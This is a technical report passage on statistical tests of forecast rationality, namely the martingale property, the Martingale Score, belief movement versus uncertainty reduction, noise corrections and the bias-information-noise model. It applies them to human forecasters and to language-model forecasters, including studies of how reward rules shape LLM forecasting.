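Most of the tests described so far compare forecasts with outcomes, so a researcher who asks about 2035 may have to wait until 2035 for the result. Some faults show up earlier, in the way a forecaster's probability for a single event changes over time. A rational forecaster can expect to change its mind, but it can't expect its forecast to rise or fall on average, because it would already have made that change. This requirement is the martingale property:

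E[p(t+1) | I(t)] = p(t)

Here p(t) is the forecast at time t, and I(t) is the information the forecaster has at that time.

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of becoming law, and a committee is about to vote on it. Bills that become law win such votes 80% of the time, and bills that fail win them 30% of the time. This bill therefore has a 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% chance of winning the vote. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a new forecast of 0.48/0.60 = 80% if the bill wins and 0.12/0.40 = 30% if it loses. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the chances of winning and losing the vote, is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, the same as the original forecast.

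This calculation uses the forecaster's own probabilities, but a researcher observes the changes that actually occur, which average zero only if the starting forecasts were about right. If a forecaster gives a probability of 60% when its information warrants 70%, later evidence will tend to push the forecast up, even if the forecaster responds to that evidence perfectly. A predictable change can therefore come from a bad starting forecast or from a bad response to later evidence.

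### Steady drift can be rational

The martingale property requires the expected change in a forecast to be zero, but it allows a rise to be more likely than a fall. The forecast for the bill, for example, has a 60% chance of rising by 20 points and a 40% chance of falling by 30.

Forecast changes on questions with deadlines are often more lopsided. The earlier event had a 10% chance of happening each month, so the correct six-month forecast was 47%. A month later, the forecast drops to 41% in nine cases out of ten and jumps to 100% in the tenth, which still averages 47%. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of forecasts on that platform, responded to Alexander's question about whether a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day was suspicious. One such decline is weak evidence of slow updating, because a correct forecast can also fall steadily.

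Counting rises and falls is therefore a poor test. A better test averages the changes across enough questions to include some of the rare large ones. With five independent questions like the six-month one, there is a 59% chance that none of the events happens in the first month, in which case all five forecasts fall. The researcher must also keep questions in the sample when they resolve, because dropping them would remove the jumps to 100% and leave only the declines.

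### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a regression of each change in belief on the belief before it:

p(after) − p(before) = a + M·p(before) + residual

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, and it is zero for a rational forecaster. Suppose a model's reasoning moves beliefs of 80% to 84% on average, and beliefs of 20% to 16%. The changes, +4 and −4 points, differ by 8 points and the starting beliefs by 60, so M is 8/60, or about 0.13. A positive score means the model tends to become surer of what it already believed, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means high beliefs tend to fall relative to low ones.

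The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. In either case, the researchers gave them no special instruction, told them to question their first opinion, or told them to argue only for it.

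The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for disputed opinions. The three negative scores all came from paper decisions where the prompt told the model to argue only for its first opinion, although the researchers expected this prompt to produce the most entrenchment. In debates about forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

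The average of 0.037 applies to each step of reasoning, so its effect accumulates. If beliefs drift away from 50% at this rate, a belief of 70% becomes about 79% after ten steps. The average includes the settings with the prompt that ordered one-sided reasoning. Without them, it is about 0.025, and the same belief reaches about 76%.

Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts. In the chain-of-thought forecasting settings, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is what always answering 50% would get, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score slightly worse than that. The association remained after He and colleagues adjusted for the model, prompt, domain and style of reasoning. It doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors, since a hard set of questions might produce both. The models tested were also poor forecasters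 by the standards of late 2026, and the best current systems may behave differently.

### Whose beliefs does the score measure?

He et al. had GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and rate how likely the answer was at the start and after every step. They used these ratings instead of probabilities stated by the models themselves because models' stated confidence is often unreliable. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.78 with DeepSeek V3's, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about 20 problems.

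The prompt asked GPT-4o for its own assessment as an independent observer, so strictly speaking, the score measures how the reasoning changes a reader's belief. GPT-4o also received all the steps at once, with an instruction to base each rating only on the steps up to that point. If later steps influenced its earlier ratings, the score is biased upwards.

Suppose some reasoning moves a belief from 50% to either 70% or 30%, with equal chances, as the martingale property allows. A judge whose first rating includes a tenth of the coming change will rate the starting belief at 52% before a rise and 48% before a fall. Higher starting beliefs then precede rises, so a rational reasoner gets a positive score. Showing the judge the reasoning one step at a time would rule out this error, but agreement between judges doesn't, because they could all be making the same mistake.

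Overcautious first ratings could also produce a positive score, because reasoning would then rightly push beliefs away from 50%. He et al. did find that reasoning tended to bring beliefs slightly closer to the truth. But higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, and the opposite should have happened if initial caution were the main explanation.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a violation of the martingale property without using a judge. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Placing five of the model's ordinary answers in the prompt removed most of the shift. The questions tested common sense, not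 forecasting, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's first answer as its settled belief.

The Martingale Score, as He and colleagues used it, measures how beliefs change during reasoning, when no fresh news arrives. It does not measure underreaction to outside news, which EvolveCast tried to detect. A model could become more confident in its first opinion as it reasons and still respond correctly, or even too strongly, to a new article.

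### Belief movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived another test from the same property. It compares how much a forecaster changes its mind with how much certainty it gains:

movement = sum of [p(t+1) − p(t)]²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is 0.25 at a forecast of 50%, 0.16 at 80% or 20%, and zero once the outcome is known. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty. In the bill example, the average movement after the vote is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3², or 0.06. Uncertainty falls from 0.24 to an average of 0.18, which is also a reduction of 0.06.

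The equality need not hold for any single question. Suppose a forecast goes from 50% to 80%, drops to 60%, and ends at 100% when the event happens. Movement totals 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.29, but uncertainty falls by only 0.25. This excess is not evidence of a fault, because a rational forecaster's forecast could also have followed other paths. If the forecast was equally likely to go from 80% to 100% or to 60%, and events forecast at 60% happen 60% of the time, the possible paths after the first rise are as follows.

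| Path | Chance | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 80%, 100% | 50% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 80%, 60%, 100% | 30% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 80%, 60%, 0% | 20% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The reason for the equality also shows what the test can detect. If a forecast changes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(2p − 1)(p − q)

This expression averages zero if q averages p. It is positive on average if forecasts above 50% tend to fall and forecasts below 50% tend to rise. Excess movement therefore means that forecasts tend to return towards 50%, and too little movement means that they tend to move away from it. If p is 50%, the expression is zero whatever q is, so the test can't detect a mistake in a revision from 50%.

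Timid and Bold, the hypothetical forecasters with equal Brier scores, both started at 50%, so their revisions alone would pass the test. A researcher can tell them apart by waiting for the outcome and adding it as a final forecast of 0% or 100%. The average movement is then 0.23 for Timid and 0.31 for Bold, while the reduction in uncertainty is 0.25 for both.

In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin explain how much data the test needs. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% will have a total movement above 2.07 on fewer than 5% of questions, so a single very erratic path can raise serious doubt. Six swings between 20% and 80% would exceed that limit. No similar limit exists for too little movement, because a rational forecast can approach certainty in tiny steps. For a sample of many questions, they suggest a total movement of at least 3 before using an ordinary significance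 test.

The test also can't detect that a forecaster missed a piece of news, because someone who never saw it can still revise rationally on everything else. Nor does the test apply directly to numerical forecasts. An inflation forecast that jumps back and forth between 1% and 5% could be rational if the forecaster thinks far more extreme values are possible. To test such forecasts, a researcher would need to know how uncertain the forecaster was each time, as well as the forecast itself. Probability forecasts avoid this problem because the uncertainty, p(1 − p), can be calculated from the forecast p.

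### Human forecasters move too much, but their revisions are slightly too small

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved more than other people's on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a stable habit. For prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. A statistical program's forecasts of baseball games moved slightly too little.

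Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how such revisions relate to accuracy. They analyzed forecasts from 515 Good Judgment Project volunteers who worked alone on 481 questions. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points with each revision. The researchers grouped the volunteers by how often and how far they revised, then measured their accuracy on other questions. The Brier scores below range from 0 to 2, twice the range used elsewhere in this report.

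| Revisions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

People who made small revisions did better mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so it doesn't follow that forecasters should make their revisions smaller. Frequent revisers started no better than others but finished with more accurate forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been larger or smaller. Shrinking the revisions by up to 30% made Brier scores as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved the scores by 0.3%. About 65% of the volunteers would have scored better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

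These results suggest slight underreaction, yet the Augenblick–Rabin test showed excess movement in the same study, except among people who made small revisions. Overconfident first forecasts could explain both. For example, someone might start at 90% when 60% is warranted and later move to 70%. This move towards the middle counts as excess movement, but it should have been larger. A developer who saw only the excess movement might train an AI forecaster to revise less, which would make its final forecasts worse. It would be better to make its first forecasts less extreme.

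### Noise looks like overreaction

Random variation in the answers can produce the same results. Suppose a model's underlying forecast is always 60%, but its stated forecast varies randomly around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. If today's answer is above 60%, tomorrow's will usually be lower, so the forecast appears to react to something and then reverse.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes what seems to be an example. The analysis tested whether one day's change in the median forecast predicted the next day's change, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Overall, a rise tended to be followed by a fall, whereas if the crowd were slow to update, a rise should tend to be followed by another rise. The reversals were more common on questions with fewer predictions, where a few new forecasts can shift the median, which is consistent with their being mostly noise.

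On the questions with the most predictions, successive daily changes had a slight positive correlation of roughly 0.1. This could indicate slow updating, but the figure is an estimate by eye, and the effect vanished over two days. According to the analysis itself, the effect is doubtful. Noise could also be hiding a weak tendency to update slowly on questions with fewer predictions.

Noise adds more to movement when a researcher asks for forecasts more often. If σ is the standard deviation of the random error, each new answer adds 2σ² to movement on average. With a σ of 5 percentage points, that is 0.005 per change, or 0.25 after 50 changes, which equals a rational forecaster's total expected movement on a question that starts at 50%. A model asked for a forecast every day could therefore fail the test even if its underlying forecast never changed.

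The Martingale Score is vulnerable too. For a forecaster who is rational apart from the noise, its expected value in a large sample is

M = −σ²/(V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the underlying beliefs across questions. If those beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise is again 5 points, M is −0.06. That is larger than the average entrenchment He and colleagues found in forecasting, and in the opposite direction. A model with a true score of 0.037 would appear to have one of −0.02.

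This kind of noise lowers the scores, so it can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores and may have hidden some entrenchment. A judge that anticipates the end of the reasoning is a different problem, because its errors are related to the changes that follow.

Noise in the forecasts that users receive is still a fault. Augenblick and Rabin similarly count people's random changes of mind as a departure from rationality, but not errors in recording what they believe. But the remedy for noise is to average several answers, rather than to give new evidence less weight as one would for overreaction. A researcher can measure the noise by repeatedly asking the model the same question with the same information.

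### Language models searching for better chemicals

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both tests on more recent models and corrected for noise. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 searched for the best combination of components, such as the base, solvent and temperature for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed three to ten experiments and then received the results, which the researchers looked up in published data. Six of the seven datasets were suitable for analysing beliefs.

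GPT-5-mini estimated, from each model's reasoning, the probability the model gave to each option being part of the best combination. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. One version of the task used the real chemical names, another used generic labels with chemical descriptions, and a third removed the chemistry and gave the options unrelated names, such as types of car or tree.

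To correct the Martingale Score, Akke and colleagues replaced part of the calculation with the belief from one round earlier:

corrected M = Cov[p(t+1) − p(t), p(t−1)] / Cov[p(t), p(t−1)]

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. A random error that raises the current belief, p(t), also lowers the next change, which biases the ordinary score. If errors in different rounds are unrelated, the error in p(t−1) is unrelated to the next change, and the bias disappears.

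A random error in one forecast affects two changes in a row, raising one and lowering the other. For a rational forecaster, the average product of successive changes is therefore −σ², where σ² is the variance of the error. The researchers used this average to estimate σ², then corrected the movement by subtracting 2σ² at each step. This correction may understate overreaction, because when a model overreacts and then reverses, some of the reversal also counts as noise.

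Both corrections were tested on a simulated rational searcher with noise added to its beliefs. Without correction, its Martingale Score was −0.035 and its excess movement per step was 0.024, which would wrongly indicate overreaction. With correction, the figures were +0.002 and −0.001, neither distinguishable from zero.

Even after the corrections, the language models appeared to overreact. When Akke and colleagues pooled the results for each version of the prompt, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty and the Martingale Score was negative in every round. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices showed the same pattern, so emphatic wording in their reasoning doesn't fully explain it.

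The evidence that beliefs moved too much is therefore good, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. Overconfident starting beliefs would also produce a large return towards the middle once data arrived. Mistaken chemical knowledge can't fully explain such overconfidence, because the pattern also appeared when the prompt removed the chemistry. But the judged beliefs were clearly overconfident, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from the models rather than the judge. If the judge exaggerated the models' beliefs, a small change of mind would look like a large one. The noise corrections don't remove such exaggeration, because they assume the errors average zero.

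### Entrenchment without data, overreaction with it

Akke and colleagues found that models gave up earlier beliefs too readily, while He and colleagues found that models became more attached to their first opinions. Both results can be right because the models in He and colleagues' study produced more of their own arguments but received no new evidence, while those in Akke and colleagues' chemical searches received experimental results in every round. Akke and colleagues describe their finding as a complement to He and colleagues' earlier one.

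Giving too much weight to the newest text in its context could cause a model to show both patterns. Suppose it gives an event a 70% chance and then writes several arguments for that view, none of which contains new information. If those arguments move it to 80%, it has become entrenched. If it then reads weak contrary evidence that warrants a fall of 5 points and drops to 60%, it has overreacted. In a related result, Akke and colleagues found that the models' choices stayed close to combinations listed in the prompt. Removing that list made the models explore more widely, but Akke and colleagues didn't test whether it also reduced the overreaction in beliefs.

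This explanation is plausible but untested, and the studies differ in other ways. The chemical study used newer models and different judges, and only Akke and colleagues corrected for noise. A direct test would use the same model and forecasting questions throughout. The researcher would ask for a probability, let the model reason without new information, and ask again. The model would then read a relevant article and give a final probability. Repeating each step several times would show how much of the change was noise. If the model habitually overweights recent text, the corrected Martingale Score should be positive for the reasoning step and negative for the article step.

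## Separating bias, missing information and noise

Averaging several of a model's answers reduces the random variation in its forecasts, but it doesn't correct probabilities that are always too high or make up for missing evidence. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) propose the bias-information-noise (BIN) model, which estimates how much each of these problems contributes to a Brier score. They developed it to find out why some participants in the Good Judgment Project did better than others.

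### Three forecasters and two coins

Their illustration is a game in which people forecast whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. With no further information, the right answer is 25%. Someone who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, and the excess is bias. Someone who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These forecasts vary with the outcome, so the variation reflects information.

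A third person hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first toss. This person also says 0% half the time and 50% the other half, but the changes are unrelated to the outcome, so they are noise. The informed forecaster's average Brier score is 0.125 and the noisy forecaster's is 0.25. Always saying 25% would score 0.19, so hearing the irrelevant toss made the forecasts worse than hearing nothing.

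### The BIN model

For real events, the BIN model imagines a hidden total, Z*, of all the signals that bear on the event, including those that have not appeared yet. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Z* follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and its mean is set by how often such events happen. The forecaster's own reading of the signals, Z, also follows a bell curve. Three parameters describe how Z relates to Z*:

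bias: μ = average of Z − average of Z*

information: γ = covariance of Z and Z*

noise: δ = variance of Z − γ

Information runs from 0 (knowing nothing) to 1 (knowing everything that will decide the event). Noise starts at 0 and has no upper limit. The forecaster turns its reading into a probability with

p = Φ(Z/√(1 − γ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The term 1 − γ is the variance of the signals the forecaster hasn't seen. If γ is 0.36 and the evidence gives a reading of 0.4, the forecast is Φ(0.4/0.8), or 69%. A bias of 0.2 would raise it to 77%, while a random error of −0.4 would lower it to 50%.

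The formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. A forecaster that knew about them would correct for them, and its forecasts would look like those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information. For example, if γ and δ were both 0.36, the apparent information would be γ²/(γ + δ), or 0.18. A low estimate of γ can therefore mean either that the forecaster found little evidence or that it found more but correctly discounted it to allow for its own noise.

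The BIN model also counts overconfidence as noise, because forecasts that are too extreme vary more than their relation to the outcome justifies. Bold, the hypothetical forecaster that always moves twice as far as the news warrants, would therefore appear noisy, even though it gives the same answer every time and averaging ten copies of it would change nothing.

### Estimating the parameters

It's impossible to tell from one wrong forecast whether bias or noise caused it, so Satopää and colleagues pool many forecasters and events. They assume that everyone in a group has the same three parameters and that, given those parameters, the events are unrelated. They then use a computer to draw thousands of sets of parameter values, favouring those that make the recorded forecasts and outcomes likely. They estimate the probability that one group has less noise than another as the share of draws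 in which it does. In simulations with 100 questions, the typical error in a parameter estimate was always below 0.14 and usually well below 0.05.

Dividing a difference in Brier scores among the three parameters is harder, because the effect of each depends on the others. Suppose one group has no information and so much noise that it says 0% or 100% at random, which scores 0.5 on events with even odds. Another group is always right and scores 0. Removing the first group's noise would leave it saying 50%, for a score of 0.25, and adding full information would then lower the score to 0. But if the information were added first, the noise would hide it and the score would stay at 0.5, so the whole gain would seem to come from removing the noise. Satopää and colleagues average each parameter's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. In this example, noise accounts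 for 0.375 of the difference and information for 0.125.

### Why superforecasters did better

The researchers applied the BIN model to yes-or-no questions from the 2011 to 2015 tournament, arranged so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. They used each person's forecast as it stood 30 days before the question resolved. Some participants had received training in probability, some worked in teams, and the best 2% each year became superforecasters and joined elite teams. The last three columns of the table show how much each parameter contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the Brier score the model predicts for the weaker group.

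| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained and trained | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained: individuals and teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

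Lower noise was the largest contributor every time. This was surprising for training, which Good Judgment had designed to reduce biases such as neglect of base rates. Superforecasters also had almost twice as much information as untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32), but their noise was lower by a larger factor (0.28 against 1.02). Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters succeed more because they are disciplined than because they read the news unusually perceptively.

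That conclusion needs some caution. The training warned people about overconfidence, so part of the "noise" it removed may have been a consistent habit of giving extreme answers. Good Judgment also chose the superforecasters for their strong past scores, which very noisy forecasters rarely achieve.

The BIN model also fits the weakest group poorly. In the last comparison, the noise contribution of 23.5% corresponds to about 0.06 Brier points, which implies a predicted score of at least 0.23 for untrained individuals, but they scored 0.19. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that a worse fit for the weaker group could falsely suggest noise reduction, but consider this implausible because the finding held across several kinds of treatment and the method recovered the right parameters in simulations.

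### Five rewards with similar scores

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the BIN model to compare language models. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions about news events, giving it only articles from before each forecast date. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

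The researchers repeated the training with five reward formulas, all of them proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the highest average reward by reporting the probability it believes. The rules penalize errors differently. If an event happens, the logarithmic rule penalizes a 2% forecast 1.7 times as much as a 10% forecast, but the Brier rule penalizes it only 1.2 times as much. Two of the rules are from the "beta" family, with one giving most weight to low probabilities and the other to probabilities near 50%.

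Turtel and colleagues then tested each version on 965 new questions, with five samples per question. The table gives each contribution as a percentage of the Brier score that the BIN model predicts for GPT-OSS-120B before training. A negative figure means the problem got worse.

| Reward | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1861 | | | |
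| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 6.06% | 1.29% | 2.60% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.75% | 3.70% | 0.44% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 6.35% | 2.16% | −0.38% |
| Beta(2,8), low probabilities | 0.1677 | 6.63% | 1.90% | 0.36% |
| Beta(8,8), near 50% | 0.1731 | 3.73% | 3.68% | −1.57% |

The logarithmic and Brier rewards produced almost the same score, but the Brier reward increased information the most, practically tied with Beta(8,8), while the logarithmic reward left the least noise. In every trained version, lower bias contributed most to the improvement, unlike in the human tournament. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the original, so the original had probably overestimated how likely events were.

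The main comparison used one training run per reward, so some of the differences could be luck. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained three versions with the logarithmic reward and three with the Brier reward. The logarithmic reward now had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, which reversed the earlier ranking. The Brier reward was still ahead on information, by 2.46%, and behind on noise, by 2.28%.

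This is decent evidence that the two rewards affect GPT-OSS-120B differently, but not that they would affect another model the same way, because the study covers only one base model, one set of questions and one set of training settings. In the main comparison, the version trained with the Brier reward wrote more than twice as much per answer as the version trained with the logarithmic reward, and the extra reasoning may explain its information gain. The contributions are estimates that depend on the BIN model's bell curves. Their sum differs from the actual improvement by one to two percentage points, which is as large as some of the contributions.

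A developer can still use the distinction to choose between the two versions. Taking the median of the five samples improved the Brier-trained version's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the logarithmic version's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. The Brier-trained version is therefore the better choice for someone who can collect several answers per question, but the steadier logarithmic version may be preferable for someone who will act on a single answer.

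### How noise imitates overreaction

Noise also affects the error-on-revision coefficient, b. Suppose a rational forecaster predicts a first-order autoregressive series whose shocks have variance v. Its forecast of the next value is ρx(t), and one period earlier its forecast of the same value was ρ²x(t−1). The difference is ρ times the latest shock, so the rational revision has a variance of ρ²v. Now add an independent random error of variance s to each forecast:

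revision: ρ × latest shock + new random error − old random error

forecast error: next shock − new random error

The new random error raises the revision and lowers the forecast error by the same amount, which gives the two a covariance of −s. The variance of the revision is ρ²v + 2s, so

b = −s/(ρ²v + 2s)

This forecaster weighs the news perfectly, but its b is still negative. At ρ = 0, the size of the noise cancels out and b equals the −0.5 mentioned earlier. As persistence rises, real news accounts for more of each revision and b moves towards zero. Researchers usually take this same pattern as a sign that people and language models overreact most to short-lived shocks.

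Noise doesn't bias the estimate of perceived persistence, which is the slope from regressing the forecasts on x(t). If each forecast is ρx(t) plus a random error unrelated to x(t), the slope is still ρ on average, though the estimate is less precise. Participants in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment had a perceived persistence of 0.45 when the true value was 0, which noise alone can't explain.

### Noise in surveys of professional forecasters

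Real survey forecasts rarely allow such a clean test. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, derive a more general version of the formula:

b = −s(1 − φ)/variance of the observed revisions

Here φ is the correlation between the random errors in successive forecasts. If an error carries over fully from one forecast to the next, it cancels out of the revision and does not distort b.

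To estimate s, they used inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Asking an economist for the same forecast five times wouldn't produce independent answers, so they followed each forecaster over many quarters. In the simplest version of their method, they regress one person's forecasts on the group's average forecast. The regression estimates how strongly that person usually responds to whatever moves the group, and they count the unexplained remainder as noise. The method doesn't require knowing the outcomes, but it can't detect an error that all forecasters share.

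Noise accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of the average squared error, about as much as bias at short horizons. It also explained between 20% and 60% of the average forecast's advantage over individual ones. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the BIN model and finds an even larger role for noise, because simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing it.

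Individual forecasters in the inflation survey had coefficients between −0.32 and −0.36. Juodis and Kučinskas calculated that independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.82 to 0.94 percentage points would produce these values in otherwise rational forecasts. They estimated the actual noise at 0.72 to 0.99 percentage points, which was enough to produce the coefficients at three of the four horizons.

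They still consider the negative coefficients robust, because reporting mistakes would have to account for most of the noise. That is a good argument that the forecasters' real expectations were not fully rational, but a weaker one that they exaggerated the news, since random fluctuations in their real beliefs would also lower b. Some of the estimated noise may instead come from private signals that forecasters weighed correctly, which would not lower b. Sung (2021) argues that noise in processing new information and in remembering old information can together explain why individuals revise too much while the consensus revises too little, a pattern that Bordalo and colleagues attribute to diagnostic expectations.

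### Could noise explain Qwen3-32B's coefficients?

Gao and colleagues found a negative b for Qwen3-32B at every level of persistence. The next table compares their figures with those of a rational forecaster whose random errors have a standard deviation of 13. The rational forecaster's figures come from the formula above, with v = 400 and s = 169, not from their study.

| ρ | Qwen3-32B's b | Noisy forecaster's b | SD of Qwen3-32B's forecasts | SD of noisy forecaster's forecasts |
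|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.50 | 18.9 | 13.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.48 | 21.1 | 13.6 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.42 | 21.3 | 15.7 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.35 | 24.9 | 19.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.28 | 34.5 | 29.7 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.23 | | |

The coefficients never differ by more than 0.06, so b alone can't show that Qwen3-32B overreacts. But Qwen3-32B's forecasts varied more than the noisy forecaster's, and adding enough noise to match their spread at ρ = 0.4 would push b to −0.46, well past the observed −0.365. Noise could match both the spread and b only if much of each random error carried over to the next forecast.

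Gao and colleagues ruled out the most obvious source of noise by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt should get the same answer. Small rounding differences on the processors can still occasionally change an answer, depending on how many prompts run together, but the researchers checked that this did not affect their main results.

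At a temperature of zero, a model can give identical answers to identical prompts and still vary erratically with details that shouldn't matter. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested language models that judge texts, including several that always picked the most likely word. Adding informal fillers to the text changed about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts, but only about 2% of a GPT model's. In a forecasting task, the irrelevant details might be the exact digits of old values in the series.

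The prompt controls don't settle the question either. Gao and colleagues' warning against extrapolation hardly changed b at ρ = 0 but halved it at ρ = 0.8, from −0.315 to −0.155. If the warning had only reduced the noise from 13 to 7.5, the formula would give a similar pattern, with b staying at −0.5 at ρ = 0 and shrinking from −0.28 to −0.15 at ρ = 0.8. The match is poorer at ρ = 0.2, where the formula gives −0.44 after the warning but the model's b was −0.344.

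The same model's forecasts of share returns are better evidence of extrapolation. Past returns explained about 63% of the variation in those forecasts after controlling for differences between companies and months, and the latest month had by far the largest weight. Noise can't produce that pattern, so extrapolation is the more likely explanation for the artificial series too. Calculating perceived persistence from the forecasts Gao and colleagues already have would test this directly. With 1,248 forecasts at ρ = 0, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.03, which is easily small enough to distinguish a model that repeats the last value from a rational model with noisy forecasts.

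### Asking the same question again

A researcher can measure a language model's noise directly by resampling, or asking the same question several times in separate conversations. If five answers are 55%, 55%, 60%, 62% and 68%, their average is 60%. The squared differences from that average add up to 118, and dividing by four, one less than the number of answers, gives a variance of 29.5, or a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If a single answer has noise variance s, the average of K independent answers has noise variance s/K, so averaging these five would reduce the standard deviation to about 2.4 points.

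Resampling also shows how much the noise worsens a model's Brier score. The expected score of a single answer equals the score of the model's long-run average answer plus the noise variance, s. A standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points therefore adds only 0.003, which would barely be visible on a leaderboard.

Turtel and colleagues don't report how much their samples vary, but the gain from taking the median gives a rough estimate. If the answers follow a bell curve, the median of five removes about 71% of the noise variance. Before training, taking the median improved the Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1788, which implies noise with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. After training, the estimate is about 7 points with the Brier reward and 6 with the logarithmic one.

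Noise of 10 points is enough to hide a serious fault. Timid, the underreacting forecaster, revises by 10 points up or down and has a b of 1. In squared percentage points, the covariance of its errors and revisions is 100, and so is the variance of its revisions. Independent noise of 10 points in both forecasts lowers the covariance to 0 and raises the variance to 300. The coefficient falls from 1 to 0, and Timid looks rational. Once resampling has supplied s, a researcher can undo the damage:

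corrected b = (covariance + s)/(variance of revisions − 2s)

For Timid this gives (0 + 100)/(300 − 200), which is 1 again.

The correction is needed even when a model's consistency score is high. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 responses to a survey of company finance chiefs. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses, and about 4% was between repeated forecasts for the same response. But b depends on the size of the noise relative to the revisions, not to the differences between questions. If a model's forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, 4% of the variance would be noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the warranted revisions also had a standard deviation of 4 points, a rational model would have a b of −0.33, the same as a diagnostic forecaster with θ = 0.5.

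### Errors that repeat in every sample

Resampling can only detect what changes from one sample to the next. A forecaster that misreads an article the same way five times has no measured noise, and neither does one that always extrapolates. The BIN model would count some of these repeated errors as noise, because its noise term includes any variation across questions that is unrelated to the outcomes. A high BIN noise estimate with nearly identical samples would therefore suggest consistent overconfidence or a consistent response to irrelevant evidence, neither of which more sampling would fix.

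The result also depends on which steps the researcher repeats. If every sample starts from the same set of articles, the measurement leaves out any variation in the search. Lu and Zhang ran a whole forecasting system twice with different random seeds, and its probabilities differed by 6 points on average. The forecast flipped in 12% of cases, even though each forecast was already the median of five answers.

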